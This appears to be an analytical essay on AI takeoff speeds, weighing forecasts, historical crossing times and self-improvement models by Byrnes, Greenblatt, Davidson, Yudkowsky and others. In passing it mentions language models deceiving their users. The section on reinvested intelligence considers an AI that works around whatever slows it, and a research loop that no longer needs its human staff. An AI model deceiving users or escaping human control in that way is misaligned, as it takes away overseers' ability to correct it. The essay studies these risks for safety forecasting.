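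If Byrnes is right, researchers could study language models for years, learn exactly when they deceive their users, and still know little about the system that eventually takes over. He therefore wants people to work out alignment methods and testing procedures for brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant. (A leading developer could go slowly on purpose, but he expects that to add months at best.)

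His scenario fits an exception that Christiano had allowed. Christiano's argument relies on many well-funded people working on the same technology, and he accepted that large jumps happen in neglected fields, as brain-like AI would be. But such a jump would be harder than AlphaGo's. AlphaGo only had to outdo programs written by one or a few people, whereas a brain-like system would have to outdo language models that have received enormous investment.

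### What could hold it at a middling level

A long middle stage needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes could not think of one. He considers the reply that speed, size and copying might help AI to reach human level, and so couldn't produce a sudden rise afterwards. He accepts that this could be true of any one advantage, but says it can't be true of all of them, because something has to be the bottleneck. He also expects neuroscience to remove small obstacles, because once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can turn to 100,000 papers on its details whenever they get stuck.

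In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed that improving efficiency would be the slow part. The first good version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat people at some specific tasks. Reducing that requirement would take substantial progress in algorithms. He expected that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster would train a system that could automate big parts of AI research.

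One comment in the same discussion put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. Brain-like AI that was 1,000 times less efficient would cost about $200 million to train. A large AI company could afford this but a group in a basement could not, so brain-like AI would probably appear first as a few expensive systems at big companies. Byrnes's estimate of the computation is about fifteen times lower. At the same efficiency, training would then cost about $13 million, which many more groups could afford. Either way there would be a middle stage, and its length would depend on how fast the cost fell.

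The AlphaZero comparison supports Byrnes if we measure progress in days, but Greenblatt if we measure it in computation. Greenblatt cited a training run of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, which rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best in roughly 25 hours. But he estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes a 30- to 300-fold increase in computation. Go programs as a whole also took many years to pass through the human range, and some that learned from human games and rules of thumb played fairly well.

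Byrnes replied that language models correspond to the older Go programs and brain-like AI to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that language models would then automate a substantial share of human work first, before a project with vast computing resources overtook the best humans over a year or two. That would still be fast, but very different from a small project unexpectedly overtaking them.

Another commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 innovations. Evolution works in small steps, and each step had to be useful when it appeared. An AI with only a few of the innovations should therefore work to some extent, perhaps as well as an unskilled person, and researchers might need years to find the rest. Someone else objected that inventors also improved the steam engine step by step, but if you copy the parts of a finished engine in an arbitrary order, it may not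 run until you add the last one.

Byrnes answered that an AI without the essential parts would not be impressive either, so it would belong to the period before his count begins. This protects his estimate by narrowing the period it covers. He counts the 0 to 30 person-years from when brain-like AI first does something impressive that language models cannot do, which could be many years after it first works.

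Greenblatt also doubted that developers would do without imitation. A brain-like learner that trained on a huge amount of human text would probably become useful earlier, and at a lower level of ability, than one that taught itself everything. Byrnes thought that making a person reflexively repeat whatever they heard would hinder their understanding, and that a hybrid would be no better than a language model. This seems the weakest part of his case, because developers could use human text without making the system repeat it by reflex. They have a strong reason to try, since it is the largest collection of worked examples in existence.

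In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* in which he calls the usual account of how language models have improved somewhat misleading. On that account, many small algorithmic advances have added up to a gain of many orders of magnitude over the years, which suggests that another kind of AI would need a similarly long series of advances. Byrnes says that, so far as this is true, the gains depend on language models' heavy use of data and computing power, which brain-like AI would not share. If he is right, the history of language models is not evidence that brain-like AI would improve slowly, or that it would improve quickly. His figure of 0 to 30 person-years still rests on his understanding of the brain.

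Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version of the scenario, in which a team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any better-funded group. Byrnes's range runs to two years, so the 3% does not cover most of it. Greenblatt gave about 10% to the broader possibility that AI would suddenly advance by at least two years' worth of ordinary progress before it could fully automate AI research. He also thought the investment boom favoured the gradual view by about two to one, because that view had predicted massive spending and Yudkowsky's had predicted almost nothing about spending either way.

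### Whether language models have stalled

Byrnes's argument matters most if language models never become dangerous themselves. In 2025 he wrote that they would never reach superintelligence, whatever training methods companies added, and that everyone would find out quite soon. For example, he expected that they would never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

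In the 2026 interview he withdrew the word "plateau", which he used to apply to language models. He said that chess engines have not plateaued, since they still get better at chess. He now claims that language models will never match the brain at certain things, above all at building new concepts on top of other new concepts for months or years. A model can keep a new idea in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. But most of what it knows is in its weights, the numbers set during training, and he doubts that a model could keep rewriting those with good new knowledge of its own. He does not think that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years would develop anything like science. He also admitted that, if pressed for a forecast in advance, he would probably have underestimated what the models could do.

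The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is the hardest result for Byrnes to explain. In 2025 he had used this problem as an example, saying that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, that billions in investment might not have either, and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. Less than eighteen months later Alpöge and Claude had proved it, though the proof was enormously long. They had no human proof to imitate, so existing human knowledge was evidently not much of a limit. Byrnes can reply that a mathematician took part and that Lean checked every step. He has pointed out that human mathematicians built their subject without such software.

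He also plays down reinforcement learning, the other main way of training these models, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes argues that most of the models' ability still comes from imitation. One reader summarised the piece as saying that imitation teaches a model something with every word, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more text to teach it something new. In the interview, Byrnes cited a finding that when reinforcement learning lets a model solve a problem on the first try, the model from before that training could usually solve it within a thousand tries.

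A thousandfold improvement may be enough, however. If the original model gets a difficult step right once in a thousand tries, it will get two in a row right once in a million and ten in a row once in 10³⁰. A model that usually gets each step right, with a checker to catch its mistakes, can complete long arguments that the original would almost never find. This may partly explain how a system that learned mostly by imitation could help prove something no human had proved.

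Results outside mathematics fit Byrnes's view better. In Epoch's tests, models relied on existing ideas and fell far short of people at inventing a training technique. Models that can't meet the ordinary standards of a research office are presumably a long way from building a billion-dollar company by themselves. So language models have not stalled in general, but they may be unable to build up new knowledge for long without a person or a proof checker to correct them.

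The progress of language models makes it more likely that the dangerous AI will be one, in which case people have been studying weak versions of it for years. But Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that there was only about a 30% chance that superintelligence would come basically from scaled-up language models, and said he was confused about the question. Strong language models might also discover the brain-like design themselves. Byrnes doubts that they will, but is not sure it would matter, because the same sharp rise would follow. The rise might be even sharper, since AI could do much of the research that he measured in person-years, and the data centres built for language models would be ready to run the result.

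## How long the phase would last

By the definition above, general AI below human level has existed since about 2020, so the phase has already lasted about six years. The hope for a safe period now depends on how much of the phase is left and how long AI will stay just below human level, where it most resembles the systems people are worried about. Researchers have studied this by measuring how long AI took to overtake people at particular tasks, and by modelling the growth of computing power and research.

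### Past crossings

In 2020 AI Impacts estimated how long AI had taken to pass through the range of human performance at several tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
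| ImageNet, a test of recognising pictures | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

These figures depend heavily on the starting skill level. Chess programs took only about twenty years to go from clearly weaker than a master to unbeatable, but AI Impacts measures from beginner level, which adds decades.

For Go, the starting date is an informed guess. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, explains that early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. She relied on estimates from a Go wiki and a successful program's author, which suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They could have reached that level at any time after the first Go program appeared in 1968, so the table gives "over 30" years.

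The end date is also partly an inference. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, but three games are too few to prove that it was the stronger player. That October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, or odds of about 8 to 1. Under the usual rating systems such odds multiply, so the October version would be at least Ke Jie's equal if the May version could win at least 11% of its games against him, or odds of 1 to 8. That seems a safe assumption, since the May version had just beaten him.

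The StarCraft dates are less certain. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts the range in 1998 because people who write StarCraft-playing programs told AI Impacts that a program able to beat a new player was probably possible from the beginning. He ends it in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The 2018 match was in StarCraft II, so the range starts with one game and ends with another. AlphaStar also compares less well with people if it is not allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

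ImageNet has the best-documented dates, though also the most unusual human comparison group. The task is to identify a picture's category, and an answer counts as correct if any of five guesses is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people, including some AI Impacts staff, got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, or a 19% error rate. The program AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. For the upper end of the human range, AI Impacts used the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures. That person's error rate was 5.1%, and a program reached 4.5% in 2015.

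If AI Impacts had set the lower end of the human range at the 11% error rate of the best of the five untrained people, AlexNet would not have reached it. GoogLeNet, which made 6.7% errors in 2014, would have, and crossing the range would have taken one or two years instead of three. The upper end of the range is also low compared with the upper end in chess. People don't train from childhood to sort pictures into categories, so nobody knows how well a person could do at it.

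### From narrow tasks to general ability

The tasks in the table are all narrow, as are the others that AI Impacts studied. Its *Range of human performance* lists only one more case, diagnosing an eye disease called diabetic retinopathy. General AI could take more or less time than these cases suggest.

The phase could last longer than AI takes to pass through the human range at any one ability, because real jobs need several. Suppose AI passes through that range at programming between 2022 and 2028, at negotiating between 2025 and 2031, and at running a laboratory between 2030 and 2036. Each crossing takes six years, but AI can't do a job that needs all three abilities until 2036, fourteen years after the first crossing began.

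The phase could be shorter because improvements in a general system tend to raise many abilities together, and because far more money now goes into AI than went into draughts. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, also shows AI reaching human level faster on newer tests. AI took until 2015 to reach that level on tests released in 1998, and took less and less time on later ones, in data up to 2023. These times are measured from a test's release, not from when AI was at beginner level, so some of the speed-up may come from AI starting closer to human level when the newer tests appeared.

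Yudkowsky has long argued that AI is likely to pass people quickly, because the range from the least to the most able human is narrow. Everyone has roughly the same kind of brain, so on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, a rather dull person and Einstein would be in nearly the same place. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady pace would be below everyone for a long time, then pass everyone in a short time and keep improving.

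Brain size gives a rough estimate of how long the phase would last. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, noted that a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. If the pattern held, a brain three times as large would go with about 60 extra points, the difference between an IQ of 70 and an IQ of 130, and about 95% of people score in that range. A language model three times as large needs about three times as much data, and so roughly ten times as much computation to train. Nearly the whole human range would then correspond to a tenfold increase in computation. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a review of Davidson's work, likewise puts the difference between less and more able people at under a factor of ten. If the computation used to train the best AI grew tenfold a year, AI would cross the range in about a year.

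The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, since no healthy adult's brain is close to three times the size of another's. The review also points out that AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, which some people cannot, so it did not approach the human range from below in the way described in the argument.

This argument and the crossing times conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different ranges. A chess beginner and a grandmaster may have very similar brains and differ mainly by ten thousand hours of practice. AI Impacts mostly measured differences in skill that come from practice, while Yudkowsky's argument is about differences in innate ability. The range due to practice seems more relevant to the safe period, because AI must match trained people to replace skilled workers. But AI doesn't have to practise at human speed, and it can copy what it has learned,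 so long human training doesn't guarantee a long crossing.

### The dispute over *The Problem*

*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 summary of its case, claimed that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it, and that this pattern was almost too common to mention.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that this claim was false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming, recognising dogs in pictures and buying things online. He said one could make it mostly true for Go only by picking a convenient task, such as beating one of the thousand best professionals, and calling that "doing Go at all".

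A defender of the document agreed that the passage was hyperbolic. By the defender's count, Go programs took about eight years, from 2009 to 2017, to go from passable to far better than any human, while chess programs took about forty years and programs that recognise dogs took about five.

The defender still thought the passage was partly right. Suppose a business needs to find dogs in pictures with an error rate below 10%. AlexNet made too many mistakes to be useful for this. A few years later a program could do it, and it was immediately faster and cheaper than a person and never got tired or bored. For the business, AI went from useless to plainly better than people in one step. The defender proposed a milder claim, that people usually become unable to compete within "just a handful of years" of AI becoming competitive with professionals.

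The dog example shows how gradual progress can have sudden effects, but the business's error limit produces the suddenness. A researcher who studied the programs from 2012 to 2015 would have seen their errors fall year by year, and could have learned from each one. That is what a safe period needs. (The example should worry people for another reason, since a dangerous act can have a minimum standard too. An attack on a computer network that nearly works does no harm.)

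Another critic objected that even the milder version changed the argument. If AI is about as good as people at programming, research and computer security for several years before superintelligence arrives, the world has those years to notice the danger and use the weaker AI to prepare. One participant thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Someone on the institute's side doubted that anyone could predict what such a window would look like well enough to rely on it, and found most of the plans for using it far-fetched.

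Greenblatt was right about the historical record. In most of the cases either of them mentioned, AI took years to get from passable to far above people, and in some it took decades. The defender's figure of a handful of years is shorter than most of AI Impacts' figures, partly because it counts from when AI could compete with professionals. This later start may be better for estimating the safe period, because a system that plays like a beginner has little in common with one that could threaten anybody.

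### Davidson's model

In January 2023, Davidson published a mathematical model of the transition, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of people's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. His median estimate was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than three months and a 20% chance of more than ten years.

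Much of this result depends on the gap between AI that could do 20% of tasks and human-level AI, which Davidson measured in effective compute. This is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a method that halves the computation needed counts as doubling the amount used. Astral Codex Ten retraces how he estimated the gap. GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁴ operations to train, and an earlier estimate for human-level AI was about 10³⁵. AI that could do 20% of tasks would fall between the two, and seemed to require at least a thousand times more effective compute than the models of the day. That left a gap of at most about nine factors of ten. The small difference between human brains suggested that the gap could be as low as one factor of ten. Davidson's best guess was four, a 10,000-fold increase.

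The length of the phase depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson expected it to rise at least fivefold a year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years to close at the lower rate and two years at the higher rate. His three-year median implies average growth of about 22 times a year. Growth that fast requires more spending, better chips, better algorithms and AI that speeds up the research.

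He also had to decide how much the tasks that AI can't yet do would hold everything up. The model borrows a formula that economists use for machines and workers. Suppose AI does half the tasks in a research project and people do the other half, and let *A* and *P* be the amount of work each contributes, compared with today. With the value Davidson chose for bottlenecks, output is

(0.5*A*^−0.5 + 0.5*P*^−0.5)^−2.

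If AI labour (*A*) and human labour (*P*) are both 1, output is 1. If *A* becomes unlimited while *P* stays at 1, output rises only to 4, because human labour still limits it. So progress can stay fairly slow despite a huge supply of AI labour until AI takes over nearly all the tasks, and much of the acceleration then comes late.

Davidson's three years cover only the last part of the sub-human phase. They exclude the time AI would need to reach 20% of tasks, and he thought the AI of early 2023 could not readily do even 1%. His percentages also count the tasks AI would be able to do, whether or not anyone used it for them. Businesses might take a decade or so to use AI that widely, but this would not delay more powerful AI if developers used their systems for research first.

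His dates now look too late. He guessed that investors would start to take AI seriously around 2034, and the model's date for human-level AI was 2043. The estimate of the interval could still be about right, since it depends on the distance between two levels of ability, not on when AI reaches the lower one.

### From an automated coder to the best experts

More recent models start later in the phase. One of the milestones in the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

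In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put 18 months between these milestones if development went at full speed. The group gave this figure "for the sake of example", to illustrate how regulators might assess risk, and said it was highly uncertain about the speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on international agreements to pause AI, uses the figure as the baseline for a mathematical model but calls it a scenario input. Gan also reports the group's actual forecasts for the same period, as of October. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, which puts the example figure at the slow end, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so all of them allow for a much longer period.

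In Gan's model, most of these 18 months are spent at the lower levels of ability. He assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between the two milestones, because the AI doing it improves, and that the effective computing power behind it doubles every year. The model then takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and about 3 months to cover the second. If this is roughly right, researchers would have over a year with systems slightly better than an automated coder, and about three months with those that come just before AI outclasses every expert.

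Part of this interval also falls outside the sub-human phase. It begins when AI can already replace programmers, and it ends when AI beats the best people in every field, which is well after it could replace an ordinary skilled worker. So even if the 18 months are accurate, the time left below human level after the first automated coder would be less than that. (Byrnes's 0 to 2 years for brain-like AI is as short, but it starts from a system that hardly anyone would notice.)

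When the Automated Coder will arrive is a separate question, and the group has changed its answer. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had. The new model relied on time horizons, which measure how long a programming task AI can complete, and included a parameter for whether the trend in them would speed up. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, criticised the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) for being too sensitive to that parameter, which by itself could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR offered a simpler model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

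By August the forecasters preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) includes a simple version, which assumes that the extra speed AI provides (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in the spring of 2028, and AI that beats the top experts would follow 18 months later, by the end of 2029.

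This calculation is also quite sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. The wait falls to about 13 months if the starting uplift is 4, the average that Anthropic employees estimated in an April survey. It rises to about 44 months if the starting uplift is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound from an experiment by METR.

The forecasters have also found reasons to expect a somewhat slower rise after the Automated Coder. In their earlier model, a better algorithm improved the best AI immediately. They added the time needed to train a new model with the algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Another of the forecasters, allowing for unforeseen delays, gave a 25% chance that some bottleneck would make the stretch last at least six months. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible.

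### Steady and accelerating progress

The effect of acceleration is easiest to see on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the best model at 161 points in August 2026 and the rate of increase at 15 points a year.

Suppose that human level is 42 points above the current best model, and that the best score rises by 14 points a year. AI will reach human level in 42 ÷ 14 = 3 years. Now suppose that the pace itself doubles every year, so that after *t* years AI is gaining 14 × 2ᵗ points a year. The total gain after *t* years is

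14 × (2ᵗ − 1) ÷ ln 2.

This reaches 42 points when 2ᵗ is about 3.08, after about 1.6 years. The first 21 points take just over a year, and the remaining 21 about seven months.

The gap of 42 points is invented, because the index has no agreed score for human level. But an error in the gap matters less if progress accelerates. Doubling the gap to 84 points lengthens the wait from 3 years to 6 at a steady pace, but only from 1.6 years to about 2.4 at an accelerating pace. Evidence that progress will not accelerate would therefore do more to support hopes of a long phase than evidence that human level is far away.

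Epoch could not supply the missing mark just by testing some people. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index but not at Epoch's office work, so no single score is likely to show that a model can replace a worker. The AI Futures Project has to infer the score of an Automated Coder from uplift and other trends.

### Forecasts in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be one of the better-known sceptics of short timelines. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He changed his mind over about three months, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026). He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is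 plausible.

AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to persuade him. In 2023 the models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve almost no high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. General AI went from worse than a schoolchild to better than any mathematician, at least at proving things, in about three years, compared with about fifty for specialised chess programs.

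Patel thinks AI research will go the same way, and that AI will then speed up its own development. He concedes that the models have made most of their progress on problems that a proof or counterexample can settle, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But Patel argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding, while an AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains a better model. The company can find one by trying many ideas and measuring the results.

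The analogy is imperfect because a training recipe is harder to check than a proof. Often the only sure way to check one is to train a large model with it. AI therefore seems likely to take longer to master AI research than it took to master mathematics. But mathematics took only three years, so AI could still master AI research before the mid-2030s.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They differ mainly over whether AI could keep improving AI very rapidly with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data.

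Even Erdil's timeline has shortened. In an earlier appearance on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Tamay Besiroglu, he expected that automating everything people can do remotely would take about another 30 years. Paul Christiano, whose argument for a slow takeoff gave many people reason to expect a long middle stage, now has one of the shortest timelines. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is compatible with his old view, because AI that improves gradually for years can still be close to superintelligence.

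Some of the remaining disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is too old for either date to be much use as a forecast now, but the 69-year gap shows how much later a date can be when people take it to include putting AI to work everywhere.

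AI could be better than people at research, hacking or persuasion long before it has automated the last job, so Erdil's 2040 date isn't a forecast of fourteen more years of weak AI. By his own estimate, there is a 20% chance that the phase ends within about two years.

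## Whether takeoff can start from below human level

Even a short sub-human phase could be safe if no system in it can set off a takeoff. The argument that none can is that improving an AI system requires understanding how it works, thinking of a change and testing it, which is hard even for skilled researchers. A less able system would mostly suggest changes that the researchers had already considered or that did not work, so it would speed up their research only slightly. The slightly better system that resulted would again add only a little, and no runaway loop would start. Goertzel uses much the same reasoning to set his threshold for a hard takeoff at a system with the general intelligence of a very clever person.

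### Hall's analysis

The fullest early version of this argument is in Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007). Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that programmers write a simple, childlike mind and then teach it, and the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference listed self-improvement among the topics to study. Over the next half century, researchers built programs that learned for a while and then stalled at a disappointingly low level. Many came to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy".

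The programs that came closest were Douglas Lenat's AM, which searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which also searched for better rules to guide its own search. Both seemed to work well at first but then stopped making progress. Hall blamed the growing size of the search. Each new concept can combine with all the earlier ones, so the number of possible next steps soon exceeds what the program can examine. Animals also have limits on what they can achieve. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they would never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they worked on it.

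Hall still thought that unlimited self-improvement was possible, because the scientific community already achieves it. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, but the community replaces its ideas over time and has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If people can build one AI as capable as a research scientist, they can build a community of them. Hall guessed that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. He suggested that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might take off. On this view, takeoff requires many AIs well above average human intelligence.

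The failures before 2007 are weak evidence about modern systems, since the early programs knew very little about the world and could barely write code. Hall's forecast has also held up badly. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. Instead, language models became good programmers while they were still failing at ordinary office work. Hall had assumed that AI would learn to improve AI only after mastering most of what an average person can do, but AI's abilities are so uneven that it did not need to master those things first.

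### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Whether a loop runs away depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose that a first improvement makes an AI better by one unit, and that the better AI can then find *k* further units of improvement. Those lead to another *k*², and so on. The total is

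1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), if *k* is below 1.

If *k* is 0.6, the AI's total gain is 2.5 times the first gain, and if *k* is 0.9, it is 10 times. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small change in *k* therefore matters far more when *k* is close to 1 than when it is low.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more work. For example, if performance grows with the logarithm of effort, 1,000 units of effort give an AI ln 1,000 ≈ 6.908 units of improvement. Reinvesting all of those raises the total to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and growth gradually speeds up as AI does more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1, and an AI improves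 itself quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing more hardware.

He cited human evolution as support for the third possibility. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. Humans also never used their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. This is some evidence against a fizzle, but we can't use it to determine the value of *k*, because evolution doesn't work by having brains design better brains.

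While people still do part of the research, *k* has a fast part and a slow part. So does the *k* of a nuclear reactor, a comparison Yudkowsky later used against Christiano. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

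Yudkowsky used this distinction for slow steps such as building chip factories, but it applies equally well to people. A company and its AI together may have a *k* above 1, because better AI helps the staff to build better AI still. If the AI alone has a *k* below 1, progress can only go as fast as the staff, and they can end it by going home. As AI takes over more of their tasks, the fast part of *k* rises. Once it passes 1 without them, the loop can speed up abruptly and no longer needs them. (Yudkowsky cautioned that uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out, whereas an AI might work around whatever was slowing it down.)

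The other influence on *k* is how quickly good ideas get harder to find. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses a common measure of this, *r*, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the research those chips can do. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra research more than doubles efficiency again, and slows if *r* is below 1, because each round adds less than the last.

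### Research needs only some abilities

The main objection to the argument for low takeoff risk is that AI research doesn't require every human ability. An AI that can't manage a shop or raise a child might still design a better training method. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler divided AI research into tasks such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires competence at everything, so a collection of separate systems could automate them one by one.

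Each system would improve the tools that the others use, so the research field as a whole would improve itself even if no single system redesigned itself. Drexler thought this was the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, because a general agent that redesigns itself would be harder to build. If he is right, a takeoff could begin before any system is as capable as a person overall, and even before AGI exists.

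Drexler nonetheless considered this kind of takeoff fairly controllable. The fast loop would produce better algorithms and designs, and people would decide what to build with them. They could check each finished application carefully without slowing down the basic research. But companies have not kept to the separate, limited systems he described. They increasingly give research to general agents that run code and direct other agents, so his argument for expecting a takeoff applies better to the AI of 2026 than his argument that people could control it.

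Partial automation can have a large effect, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80 of them. If AI does its tasks in almost no time, people can finish the rest in 20 days, and the project goes 5 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work at negligible time cost, the speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

With 95% of the work automated, the project takes 5 days instead of 100, which is 20 times as fast. Automating the first half of the work saves 50 days but only doubles the speed, while going from 80% to 95% saves 15 days and quadruples it. An AI could therefore be unable to do the last 5% of research, perhaps because it can't tell which questions are worth asking, and still make research 20 times as fast.

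The formula assumes that nobody needs to check the AI's work. If AI replaces 80 days of human work but people need 10 days to check the result, the project takes 30 days instead of 20, and the speed-up falls from 5 to 3.3. But the formula may also be too strict. It gives a speed-up of 2 when AI does half the tasks, whereas the formula in Davidson's 2023 model allowed up to 4, because it let plentiful AI work partly make up for scarce human work.

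AI can speed up research greatly without causing a takeoff. If it never learns to do more than 95% of the tasks, research levels off at 20 times its original speed. A runaway loop requires either that AI's share of the tasks keep rising or that good ideas stay easy enough to find. Faster research makes a rising share more likely, because automating the remaining tasks is itself a problem in AI research.

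### Computing power as a limit

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A team with 20 times as many ideas but no more chips will mostly have a longer queue of experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. If the supply of chips is fixed, the earlier speed-ups shrink considerably.

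| Share of research tasks AI does | Speed-up of research labour | Speed-up of progress with the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 5.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 12.6 times |

The exponents are uncertain, but in any model where labour and experiments both matter, limited computing power can greatly reduce the effect of automated research without eliminating it.

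Better methods seem to have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. AI can help find better methods right away, but it could do little to speed up progress that came mainly from larger training runs, because companies would have to wait for more chips.

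But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company may need an enormous number of experiments to find a method that lets the final training run use little computing power. So his evidence weakens one version of the reply, that progress requires ever larger models, and supports the other, that it requires many experiments.

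It's also unclear how much the methods would have improved without more chips. Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson's example is "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a network processes each input. With numbers he made up, it might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that discovers the method and then buys more chips will record a larger gain than its old chips would have allowed. Estimates of *r* from past progress are therefore too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware.

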